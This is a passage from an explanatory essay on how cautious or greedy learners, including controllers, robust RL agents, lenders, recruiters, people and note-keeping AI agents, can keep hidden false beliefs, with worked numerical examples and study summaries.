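With Q = R = 1, the best gain is k = abp/(1 + b²p), where p is the positive solution of p = 1 + a²p/(1 + b²p). For a = 1 and b = 1, this gives p = 1.618, a gain of about 0.618 and a closed loop of 0.382. If the true system instead has a = 1.309 and b = 1.5, deviations left alone would grow by 31% per step, but the input is also stronger, so a gain of 0.618 produces the same closed loop, 1.309 − 1.5 × 0.618 = 0.382. The deviations, inputs and costs then have the same distribution in both systems, so no alarm could distinguish them. Yet the best gain for the second system is about 0.683.

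The number p is also the lowest achievable average cost per step when the noise has variance 1. A controller with a gain of 0.618 has an average cost of 1.618 per step in either system, while the best controller for the second system would average 1.596. The difference is about 1.4%, or roughly 2,200 units of cost over 100,000 steps.

Liu calls a change in the system invisible if it leaves the closed loop unchanged while the controller keeps its current best gain. In the scalar case this happens whenever a rises by k times the rise in b, as it does here, since 0.309 is 0.618 × 0.5. Controller identifiability is the condition that no invisible change moves the best gain. In matrix form, with K for the best gain and δA and δB for a change in the system, it requires that

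if δA − δB·K = 0, then DK = 0,

where DK is the rate at which the best gain changes in that direction. Liu proves that if this holds, every sufficiently close system with the same closed loop under the current gain also has exactly the same best gain. A controller that cannot tell these systems apart then loses nothing by it. In the scalar system with a = b = 1, the condition fails when both numbers are unknown, because the best gain starts to move by about 0.24 per unit of b along the invisible line.

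The condition also determines how fast the unavoidable regret grows. Regret is the reward lost over a period of time, here the extra cost, compared with the best policy for the true environment. Liu gives the controller a starting model and places the true system within a constant times T^(−1/4) of it, where T is the number of steps. Liu then considers the smallest worst-case regret that any learning rule can achieve over all systems in this neighbourhood. Under some regularity conditions on the noise, there are three cases, which the scalar system can illustrate.

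| Unknown numbers | Best gain | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| b, with a known to be 0 | never changes | stays bounded |
| a, with b known and not 0 | changes, but only when the closed loop does | grows like log T |
| a and b, with neither equal to 0 | changes even when the closed loop does not | grows like √T |

If a run lasts a million steps instead of ten thousand, log T is one and a half times as large and √T is ten times as large.

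In the square-root case, the true system is so close to the starting model that a controller that kept its original gain forever would be off by at most about T^(−1/4). Its loss per step is proportional to the square of that error, so its regret over T steps is also of order √T. When controller identifiability fails, even the best learning rule therefore improves on never learning by at most a constant factor in this case, because it can detect a change that is invisible under its best feedback only by departing from that feedback, which lowers its reward. If the error has a fixed size, as in the worked example, a controller that never departs from its rule loses the same amount at every step, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

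In other systems, a controller can go forever without learning a parameter and perform no worse. One of Liu's examples has a second component with no memory, y(next) = b·u₂ + noise. Any input there can only worsen performance, so the best choice is u₂ = 0 whatever b is, and the controller never learns b. Liu uses this idea to build an algorithm that estimates only the visible part of the unknown parameters. In simulations of another system over 16,384 steps, the error in the invisible parameter persisted while the error in the gain shrank.

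But an error can stop being harmless when something else changes. In the simulated system,

x(next) = (0.6 + μ)·x + u + noise

y(next) = 0.5μ·x + ν·(0.3x + u) + noise.

When μ is zero, the best rule is u = −0.3x. The bracket in the second line is then zero, so ν has no effect and the controller can ignore it. If μ changes, the best rule moves away from −0.3x, the bracket is no longer zero, and ν has an effect. If the controller still ignores ν, its gain will be wrong by about μν/4 when μ and ν are small. An auditor who declares an unvisited part of the model irrelevant is therefore assuming that the rest of the world will stay roughly as it is.

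Liu's theory concerns optimal control. It measures regret against the best controller for the true system and has no worst-case objective. A further calculation with the scalar example shows what a pessimist would do. Suppose the pessimist's uncertainty set contains just the two systems above. A gain of 0.618 has a cost of 1.618 per step in both. Any other gain has a higher cost in the first system, and therefore a higher worst-case cost. An experiment would also add cost if the first system were the true one. The pessimist therefore settles on 0.618, the one gain at which the two systems look identical. With a gain of 0.683, the closed loops would be 0.317 and 0.285, and the controller would eventually learn which system it had.

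### A bad state that training never reaches

A hidden danger leaves the agent unprepared for a place it may later enter. This problem is familiar to designers who train an agent in one environment, such as a simulator, and then use it in another. A common precaution is to use the policy that is pessimistic over all environments within some distance of the training environment. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may be unable to find that policy however long it trains.

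The proof uses two environments, each with a good state that pays 1 per step and a bad state that pays 0. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. In the bad state the agent has two actions, and the right one is more likely to lead back to the good state (for example, with probability 0.9 rather than 0.3). The two environments differ only in which action is the right one.

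During training the agent stays in the good state and collects a reward of 3 in every episode. It never sees the bad state, so it learns nothing about the two actions there. But the worst-case objective allows an adversary to change the environment. Suppose the adversary may move up to 0.1 of the probability at each transition. It will use this to send the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1, and to lower the chance of a return from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.3 to 0.2. The worst-case value of a policy is then

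1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × (0.8 or 0.2),

which is 2.79 if the policy takes the right action in the bad state and 2.73 if it takes the wrong one.

Here regret has a slightly different meaning, since the agent loses no reward in training. Lu and colleagues add up, over the episodes, the gap between the best worst-case value and the worst-case value of the policy the agent is using. The gap is 0.06 for a policy that always takes the wrong action in the bad state. The training data have the same distribution in both environments, so the agent's choice in the bad state can't depend on which environment it is in. If it gives the right action a 70% chance in one environment, it gives the right action only a 30% chance in the other. In at least one of the two, its average regret is therefore 0.03 per episode or more. That makes 30 after 1,000 episodes and 30,000 after a million. In general the regret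 is at least

ρ × (p − q) × K / 2,

where ρ is the probability the adversary may move, p and q are the success rates of the two actions in training, and K is the number of episodes.

The bound grows with ρ. A designer who wants protection against larger changes gives more weight to the bad state, but the agent still has no data about it. The result also holds if the agent has a tiny chance of reaching the bad state in training. Lu and colleagues note that this probability could be 2^(−H), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 30 steps, that is about one in a billion, and the agent would need a number of episodes exponential in H to learn what to do there. They call the problem the curse of support shift, because the worst-case environment puts probability on states outside the support of the training data, which is the set of states that training can reach. A designer who could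 start a simulator directly in the bad state would avoid the difficulty.

Learning from training alone becomes possible again if, in at least one state, even the best policy has a worst-case value of zero. Lu and colleagues call this assumption vanishing minimal value. It holds, for example, when there are fail-states, which give no reward and which the agent can never leave. The adversary then does the most damage by sending the agent to a state with zero value, where its choice of action makes no difference to the worst case. Any remaining uncertainty is about states that training can reach. The assumption fails in the hard example because the right action in the bad state is worth 0.8.

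Under this assumption, their algorithm keeps regret to order √K. It adds a bonus to the estimated worst-case value of actions with few observations, so it explores during training while still optimizing for the worst case. It also needs fewer episodes as ρ rises, although the hard example might suggest that it would need more.

The assumption makes a harmful hidden error irrelevant, since an agent doesn't need to know how to act in a state where nothing helps. This fits some problems. Lu and colleagues apply their algorithm to a model of inventory control with an absorbing emergency state, which the agent cannot leave. In other problems the agent could recover from the bad state if it knew how, so the assumption would be false. It may be impossible to tell from training data whether the agent could recover, because training may never reach the relevant states. A designer can't solve this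 by adding an artificial fail-state to the model. The addition is harmless when ρ is zero, but otherwise it changes the problem, because the adversary can send the agent there.

Later work looks for other conditions. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, argue that fail-states help because they determine the direction of the worst change, and that this advantage disappears under some other ways of measuring the distance between environments. They instead propose a condition on the training environment, based on the supremal visitation ratio, which measures the mismatch between the training dynamics and the dynamics the agent may face in use. When this ratio is large, states that are rare in training can become common in use. Their algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of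 episodes if the ratio is finite, but learning can become exponentially hard if it is unbounded. *ORVIT* (2025) aims to avoid structural assumptions altogether, which can succeed only for some kinds of uncertainty set because every algorithm fails on the example of Lu and colleagues.

Problems with several agents are harder still. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) gives an example with only one state, where support shift can't arise, but regret is still at least as large as in an ordinary bandit problem with one option for every combination of the agents' actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) proves that regret can grow more slowly than the number of episodes if a certain measure of the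 problem's complexity is finite. For the kind of uncertainty set that Lu and colleagues use, its bound still includes a term for coverage, the condition that the data include enough examples of everything the judged policy would do.

### Small errors that grow under new conditions

Training data often include a few visits to the places that later become important, but a model can fit the data well on average and still be badly wrong about those visits. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies how much worse such a model can perform when conditions change.

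Their basic construction can be illustrated with deliveries. Suppose that a delivery succeeds with probability 50% whatever the weather, and that 1% of the days in the training data are icy. The designer has two candidate models. One predicts 55% on all days. The other correctly predicts 50% on ordinary days but predicts 99% on icy days. The average squared error is 0.0025 for the first model and about 0.0024 for the second, so a designer who uses least squares chooses the second, and more data would only confirm that choice.

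In a later winter, every day is icy. The second model's squared error jumps to about 0.24, 100 times its training value, while the first model's stays at 0.0025. In general, suppose some model in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere, and no situation becomes more than C times as common as it was in training. Even with unlimited data, least squares can then have a squared error of up to about C × ε², although a model with an error of only ε² was available. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

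A pessimistic agent can have the same problem if its uncertainty set is based on the model's average error. A designer might use the root of the average squared error, about five percentage points, as the margin of error for every day. The set would then include only success rates of 94% or more for icy days, when the true rate is far lower. Because the model fits well on average, the agent would wrongly treat the trip as safe and set out in the icy winter, planning for a worst case of 94%.

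Amortila and colleagues also give a remedy, disagreement-based regression, which compares models only on the cases where their predictions differ by more than a threshold, such as 3ε. In the example, ε is five percentage points, so the threshold is fifteen. The two models differ by five points on ordinary days and by 44 on icy ones, so the method compares them only on icy days and chooses the one that predicts 55%. With enough data, the squared error of the chosen model is at most 17ε², however large C is.

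The remedy works only if the class contains a model that is nearly right everywhere, including in places the agent has hardly seen. If the designer knows only that some model is nearly right on average over the training data, no method that picks a model from the class can avoid the amplification in general. The procedure also seems to require too much computation to be practical. When an agent uses recorded data to estimate the long-run value of actions, the remedy still works if the data meet a strong condition on how well they cover what candidate policies would do, but under a weaker condition an error proportional to ε√C is unavoidable.

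C must also be finite. As icy days become rarer in the training data, C grows, and so does the possible error. If the data contain no icy days, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Two models that differ only on icy days then fit the data equally well, so any mistake about icy days is a hidden error.

### Is excessive pessimism a graceful failure?

Cohen, who worked with Hutter to design the pessimistic agent described earlier, argues for pessimism in the post *Safety cases for Pessimism*. He proposes training an agent inside a world-model chosen by an adversary. The model must fit the recorded data almost as well as the best model does, but within that limit the adversary tries to give the agent low rewards. Cohen accepts that the agent can't act if the adversary can find a plausible bad ending for every action. But he argues that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, the result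 is a "graceful failure" rather than a catastrophic one.

World A mostly supports the claim. The carrier loses about 300 deliveries over 1,000 days, but it doesn't fall into a trap, and its owner could switch it to the other route at any time. But no alarm will ever prompt the owner to switch, so the total loss has no limit. Whether the failure is graceful also depends on the parcels' contents, because a late delivery of medicine may do irreversible harm.

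In World B, when the known route is open, avoiding the untried route protects the carrier from a danger it doesn't know about. The carrier avoids that route because it looks unreliable. Daily trips on it would have a 63% chance of causing an irreversible loss within 1,000 days.

If the known route is closed, the carrier can stay at home, which delivers nothing, or take the untried route, whose success rate is at least 20% under every model in its set. The pessimistic carrier takes the untried route because even the worst case is better than delivering nothing. After 100 trips without a loss, it will have seen about 40 successes, and its range will have narrowed to roughly 30% to 50%. Its worst case has improved and its models fit the data, so it has no reason to stop. But the chance of a loss within the first 100 trips is about 10%, and it reaches 50% after 693 trips, less than two years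 of daily deliveries. The loss is catastrophic, and it can happen even though the carrier follows the worst-case rule throughout.

Cohen could reply that this carrier isn't pessimistic enough. His adversary may choose any model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and before the first trip, a model with a deadly untried route fits perfectly. So an agent of his design would probably take the danger into account, unless such a model were too complex for the adversary to use. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim depend on the worst case in the set being at least as bad as the truth, a condition the carrier's models fail in World B.

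Suppose the designer adds a one in 1,000 risk of irreversible loss to every model of the untried route, and counts such a loss as equal to L deliveries. In the worst case, a trip is now worth 0.2 − L/1000 deliveries, so the carrier stays at home if L is above 200. Since the true success rate is 40%, the trips are worth making as long as L is below 400. For values in between, the carrier is too cautious, but it loses the equivalent of less than 0.2 deliveries a day. This is a graceful failure in Cohen's sense, provided staying at home is harmless.

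Adding more pessimism can undo this. Suppose that, while the known route is still open, the original carrier's designer begins to worry about landslides and lowers that route's worst case to 15%, but leaves the untried route's at 20%. The carrier then switches from the known route, which is safe, to the untried one, where in World B it risks an irreversible loss on every trip.

If an uncertainty set is so large that it includes a total loss for every option, even staying at home, all the options have the same worst case. The max-min rule then can't rank them, and the agent's choice depends on how ties are broken. Cohen's remark that such an agent can't act assumes that doing nothing is available and safe. Without a safe default, the agent may take any option, including a harmful one.

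One remedy in *Safety cases for Pessimism* is to make the agent pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether it is lying, and risk-neutral about everything else. This would not help the carrier in World A, where even an optimistic agent with the same models would keep to the known route. It would help in World B if the designer made the carrier pessimistic about whether a trip could end in an irreversible loss, and if at least one of its models allowed for that possibility.

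## Measured cases in lending, hiring, human learning and AI agents

The parcel carrier is invented, but banks, employers and AI agents face the same problem, and researchers have measured or simulated its effects on them. None of the decision-makers in these studies follows the max-min rule. Most are greedy, meaning they choose whatever looks best on their current estimates and place no value on information. A greedy agent doesn't assume the worst about what it doesn't know, so it usually forms a false belief for some other reason, such as a run of bad luck. It can then be as unlikely to correct that belief as a pessimistic agent would be.

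### Loans that nobody made

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Records of this kind have selective labels, and a bank that learns from them has one-sided feedback. If the bank scores applicants with a model and regularly retrains it on the loans it has made, the training data for the new model includes no repayment outcomes for the people the old one rejected.

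Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a greedy lender may never correct a false rejection. In their construction, one group makes up a tenth of applicants and has no features in common with the rest, so loans to other people teach the lender nothing about it. Suppose a loan to this group earns €100 on average, with a standard deviation of €1,000, and the lender starts with the results of 25 such loans. The average of those results has a standard error of €200, so there is a 31% chance that it is below zero. If it is, the greedy lender rejects the whole group and gets no more results with which to correct its estimate. Over the next 10,000 applicants, it turns away about 1,000 people and forgoes about €100,000.

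A pessimistic lender would do worse with the same 25 results. If it lent only when the bottom of the usual 95% interval was above zero, it would reject this profitable group 93% of the time. An optimistic lender that required only the top of the interval to be above zero would reject the group less than 1% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues then used ten public datasets to compare a greedy learner with an adaptive one, which adds a bonus to its estimate for cases unlike those it has already accepted. The datasets contain every outcome, but the experiment hid the outcomes of rejected cases. Each learner started with 5% of the data and decided on the remaining cases as they arrived. A decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with a model fitted to the complete dataset, and the loss is the sum of the wrongly decided cases' distances from the cutoff. The table gives average losses over ten random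 splits for five of the datasets, with the cutoff set so that half the cases fall below it.

| Dataset | Cases | Linear model: greedy | Linear model: adaptive | Logistic model: greedy | Logistic model: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 20.3 |
| Australian credit | 690 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 61.0 | 34.9 |
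| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 164.2 | 74.6 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 239.5 | 144.9 | 43.5 | 42.6 |

Across ten datasets and two cutoffs, the adaptive learner had the lower loss in every comparison with a linear model and in 17 of 20 with a logistic one, and the other three were nearly tied. The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive learner, because Jiang and colleagues tuned its bonus for each dataset and a greedy learner has nothing to tune. Loss over a finite run also can't distinguish a false rejection that would have lasted forever from one that the learner was slowly correcting. Jiang and colleagues also mention earlier work on spam filtering in which a simple greedy filter did better than one that let some rejected messages through at random.

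Unlike false rejections, false acceptances produce evidence of the error, since a bank that wrongly trusts a group lends to it, sees the defaults and revises its estimate. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for neural networks based on this asymmetry. When the current model rejects an applicant, the method sometimes adds that applicant to the data as if the loan had been repaid and trains a second model on the result. It makes the loan if the second model predicts repayment. One invented repayment is enough to change the prediction when there is little data about similar people, but not when the data contain many defaults among them.

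They tested the method on the income and marketing data and on images of handwritten digits, where "accepting" meant betting that an image showed a 5. A correct acceptance earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and a rejection earned nothing. Each of five runs lasted 2,000 steps, with 32 cases per step. The method matched or beat greedy learning on all three tasks. Among the cases that the ordinary model rejected, the method was three to five times as likely to accept one that deserved acceptance as one that didn't. None of these tasks involves real loans, so they test the feedback rule but provide little evidence about banking.

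Applicants can also respond to a lender's rule, for instance by changing their finances to satisfy it. If the lender sees every outcome and applicants respond mildly enough, repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the population it helped to create. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that this can fail when the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepted.

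Every applicant in the counterexample would repay. One in ten is of type +1 and the others are of type −1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. It puts the chance of repayment at 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for type +1 and at 1/(1 + e^θ) for type −1, and the lender accepts anyone with a chance of at least 50%. No value of θ gives both types a high chance, so the model is misspecified. A lender who saw every outcome would choose θ = 0, which gives everyone a 50% chance, and would accept them all. But a lender who starts with any θ above zero rejects type −1, sees only type +1 applicants, who all repay, and raises θ to its upper limit. If that limit is 3, the model gives type −1 a 5% chance of repayment. The applicants don't respond to the lender's rule, so the harm comes entirely from the missing outcomes.

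Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, starting from real credit-score data. In the simulation, a model moves an applicant's credit score by

ε × (true chance of repayment − 0.5) × (the model's estimate of that chance).

With ε = 50, an applicant whose true chance is 70% gains 9 points if the model's estimate is 90%, but only 3 points if the estimate is 30%. A false rejection therefore also limits the score gain that might have qualified the applicant for a loan later.

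Retraining only on accepted applicants gave a result further from the full-information solution than a method that also set limits on how rejected applicants might have repaid. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, presumably because earlier models had rejected much the same people. The better method requires an estimate of how sharply repayment can change between similar applicants, which can't be obtained from accepted loans under a fixed cutoff. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this from data, they used a small set of applicants accepted at random.

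These lenders got stuck in different ways. The lender in the theorem by Jiang and colleagues tried the group, was misled by noise and dropped it, and its greedy policy then preserved the error. The lender in the counterexample never tries type −1. Every outcome there is certain, so a bad starting model and greedy retraining are enough to keep it stuck without any noise. Real banks also have reason to be cautious. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) note in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* that a bad loan often costs a bank far more than a good one earns. They add that a model that initially overrates one demographic group's risk collects less data about that group, so later models can inherit the bias or make it worse.

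### Applicants whom nobody interviewed

Employers have the same gap in their data, because they never learn how a rejected applicant would have done in an interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

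Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two algorithms. Both algorithms first learned from the 2,617 applicants who got interviews, out of 48,719 applications that arrived before 2018. They then chose among the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. The first algorithm, an ordinary supervised model, picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for unusual applicants and ranked people roughly by the top of the margin of error around their estimated chance. Both retrained after every 100 applicants and chose as many people as the recruiters had.

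| Screener | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Each group's share can be calculated directly because the company recorded demographic data for all applicants. The last column is harder to calculate because the algorithms chose many people whom the recruiters had turned down. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

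The first comparison covered only applicants who got interviews. Those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. Scores from a model of the recruiters' own preferences had almost no relation to who was hired, and if anything the relation was slightly negative. But this comparison could be unfair to recruiters, who may have been good at screening out hopeless applicants before the interview.

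The second method, which produced the figures in the table, uses interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants who weren't interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty people with a certain profile, each of those interviewed counts twenty times. This is sound only if the recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and worked from largely the same standardised information. The method also needs recruiters to have interviewed at least a few people of every kind an algorithm would choose, because it has nobody to count for a profile they always rejected.

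The third method uses the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, so some people got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline cases, those whom the exploring model rated highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. People chosen by strict recruiters did no better than people chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters weren't using valuable private insight.

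The evidence against the recruiters is fairly strong, but the case for exploring over greedy screening is weaker. The greedy supervised model had the higher estimated hiring rate, 32% against 27%, so the company would have lost nothing measurable by using it over these sixteen months. Li and colleagues cite theory that favours exploration in the long run, but they can't test it with their data. The algorithms could learn only from applicants whom they chose and the recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring model picked fifty theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn only from those five. The measure of quality also comes from the company's own decisions, so a prejudice shared by all its interviewers would look like a real difference between applicants.

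Some Black and Hispanic applicants were interviewed here, but few were. The supervised model selected so few of them because it was greedy, meaning that its selections didn't factor in the value of what an interview might reveal. The study doesn't establish why recruiters chose as they did, and haste or prejudice could explain their choices as well as caution could.

### People who stop after a bad start

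Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. Psychologists call the corresponding bias in people the hot stove effect. Someone whose first meal at a restaurant is bad doesn't go back, so they never learn that the cook was having an off day. If the first meal is unusually good, they return, and the next few visits correct their impression.

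*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows mathematically that the bias appears even if people only try the option less often, without stopping altogether. Suppose an option's results are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of those two results is positive, or once more if it isn't. The learner's estimate is the plain average of all the results. Across many such learners, the mean estimate is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of the estimates are negative.

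The reason is dilution. A learner whose first two results average +1 adds ten more results with an expected value of zero, which brings the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner who starts at −1 adds just one, and the expected final average is still −2/3. Denrell's formula for the bias is, with a threshold of zero,

−σ√k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h)),

where σ is the standard deviation, k the number of first tries, h the number of further tries after a good start and l the number after a bad one. If l is 0 instead of 1 in the example, so that a bad start ends the matter, the bias grows from −0.141 to −0.235. If l equals h, it disappears.

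Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who trust a small sample less than a learner using the plain average would. With normal distributions, most of them still end up below the average they started from whenever a good start leads to more tries. Their beliefs are right on average over the whole population of learners and options, with a minority of larger overestimates balancing the many smaller underestimates.

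The hot stove effect begins when noise makes an option look worse than it is, and it continues because the learner prefers options that have gone well. The learner doesn't need to be cautious for this to happen. The bias fades in the long run if the learner still tries the neglected option sometimes, but remains if the learner stops for good.

False beliefs can also persist when outcomes have no noise. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) studies "learning traps", in which a person forms a stable false belief despite extensive experience. Discussion slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe the task, in which people repeatedly decide whether to open a package. Opening a package that is both blue and square gives −1, opening any other package gives +1, and leaving a package alone gives 0. The same kind of package always gives the same result.

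People who saw results only for the packages they opened tended to focus on a single feature, while people who saw results for all packages focused on both. Somebody who opens a blue square package, loses, and concludes that blue is bad will then avoid blue round packages too. Every package this person opens from then on pays 1, so the rule seems to work perfectly. If there are two colours and two shapes, all equally common, this rule earns an average of 0.5 per package, while the correct rule, which is to avoid only blue squares, earns 0.75.

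This person has tried the dangerous package, but may never have tried the harmless one that resembles it. They avoid the harmless one because they generalise too broadly, and the wish to avoid another loss then keeps them from discovering the mistake. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), distinguishes this from the usual account of the hot stove effect, which involves a single option with random results.

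Children fall into the trap less often than adults. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (2022), Liquin and Gopnik gave a task of this type to adults, preschoolers and children in the early school years. In three studies, the children explored more than the adults and learned the true structure of the task better. The third study found that the children explored more even though they understood that their choices were risky. Exploring meant taking losses that the adults avoided, and Gopnik writes in The Wall Street Journal's *Why Children Learn Better Than Adults* that the children learned more "but at a cost". Whether the adults were wrong to stop exploring depends on how long they would have gone on playing, because a better rule takes time to make up for the losses involved in finding it.

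In the experiment in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), adults usually chose to learn about the options they were least sure of. They turned to familiar options when their overall uncertainty was especially high. This resembles caution, but the paper interprets it as a way to save mental effort, since choosing between poorly understood options takes longer than repeating an earlier choice. The habit was associated with worse learning only after adjusting for how much each person generally sought out uncertainty.

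### Agents that believe their own notes

Some AI agents now learn by writing notes to themselves, so researchers can delete one belief and see what changes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an AI coding assistant, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task and were left alone for thirty hours, with instructions that described them as curious and easily bored. Every hour the program cleared the conversation and reset the island, so an agent kept only what it had written in its files.

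Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent one hour for each of four tasks and compared it with a fresh copy that had no notes. Experience generally helped. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the 13 fresh ones. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, while the fresh ones averaged 3.5. But the two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower, and two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any fresh agent.

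Agent 7 was among the weakest builders of five-block towers. It had wrongly written in its notes that the command for placing a block couldn't stack blocks reliably and that throwing them was better. Cloos and colleagues compared five one-hour runs with this belief in the notes and five with every mention of it erased. The agent built significantly taller towers without it. This is good evidence about this agent, because its model stayed the same while its notes changed. It doesn't show how common such notes are, because the researchers chose this agent for its poor performance.

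The note probably came from a few failed attempts, which would mean agent 7 tried placing blocks and gave up. Agent 12's problem was a technique it had never found, not a false note that someone could delete. It never recorded the combination of moves needed to jump onto a platform, and it never stood on one in thirty hours or in the later tests. Instead, it drew shapes on the ground with the cubes, a new one in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

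An agent can more easily correct a note that is too optimistic because it keeps using the skill it has misjudged, like a bank that lends to bad customers. Agent 10 counted ten successes out of ten at juggling two blocks and recorded that it could do so without fail. It then tried fifty cycles, which its program completed in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised that it had been catching most of the blocks almost before they left its reach. It corrected its notes and did ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

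Agent 9 corrected a mistake in the other direction. It had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed. Early in its run it tried again from a greater height, and the rock stayed where it was put. The agent stood on the rock to try to reach the highest point of the island, and soon found that throwing the rock hard enough produced new blocks where it landed. It had a reason to doubt its note, since it wanted to get higher and the rock might help. Agent 7 had less reason to doubt its own note because it could build tolerably well by throwing blocks, and an agent with a workable substitute can leave a false note uncorrected indefinitely.

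## Checking untried actions with data from elsewhere

The parcel carrier could learn about the untried route without driving it if somebody else already had. Suppose a neighbour takes the untried route on a random 10% of days and the known route on the rest. After 1,000 days in World A, the neighbour's records contain about 100 trips on the untried route, about 90 of them successful. Every model in the carrier's uncertainty set puts the route's success rate at 50% or less, so the records refute the whole set. Off-policy data, meaning records produced by a policy other than the one being judged, can expose a hidden error because the other policy visited different state-action pairs.

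### Reweighting somebody else's record

In this example the carrier only has to count. If the judged policy mixes several actions or reacts to the situation, an analyst can use importance weighting, which Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the judged policy takes action a in state s, and β(a | s) for the same probability under the policy that produced the records. For a single decision, the estimated value of π is

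(1/n) × sum over all n records of ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) ) × r.

A reward gets more weight if the judged policy would take the action more often than the recorded policy did. Suppose the carrier wants to judge the policy of always taking the untried route. Each of the neighbour's 100 trips on that route has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each of the other 900 days has a weight of 0/0.9 = 0. With 90 successes on the route, the estimate is 10 × 90 / 1,000 = 0.9, which is right.

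The estimate is right on average as long as the recorded policy has some chance of taking each action the judged policy might take. But it gets noisier as that chance shrinks. If the true success rate is m and the neighbour takes the route with probability p, one weighted reward has a variance of m/p − m². The table applies this formula to 1,000 days in World A.

| Neighbour's chance of taking the untried route each day | Expected trips | Weight of each trip | Standard error of the estimate |
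|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 3 points |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 9 points |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 30 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 95 points |

In the last row, the neighbour may well never take the route, which makes the estimate 0%. One successful trip makes it 100%, and two make it an impossible 200%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of days prevents impossible values and cuts the error in the 10% row from nine points to about three, but this method still needs at least one trip.

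If the recorded policy never took the action, the data contain no outcomes for that action to reweight. Suppose the carrier uses its own 1,000 days on the known route to judge a policy that picks either route by coin toss. Each day has a weight of 0.5/1, so 600 successes give an estimate of 30%, which in effect counts every trip on the untried route as a failure. The true figure is 75% in World A and 50% in World B.

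A low effective sample size is a common warning sign of a noisy estimate. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. The neighbour's 1,000 days have an effective size of only 100 for judging the untried route. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests this figure as a way to rank estimates by risk in advance, in a setting where the recorded policy gives every action some probability. The problem in that setting is noise, which more data would reduce. But effective size can be high even when actions are missing from the record. The carrier's own record has an effective size of 1,000 for judging the coin-toss policy, because all the weights are equal. The average weight shows the problem, since it should be close to 1 but is 0.5 because half of what the judged policy would do is missing.

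Analysts sometimes find randomness elsewhere in the record. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) deals with websites that always show a given user the same ranking. Its method uses variation in users' clicks instead of variation in the rankings.

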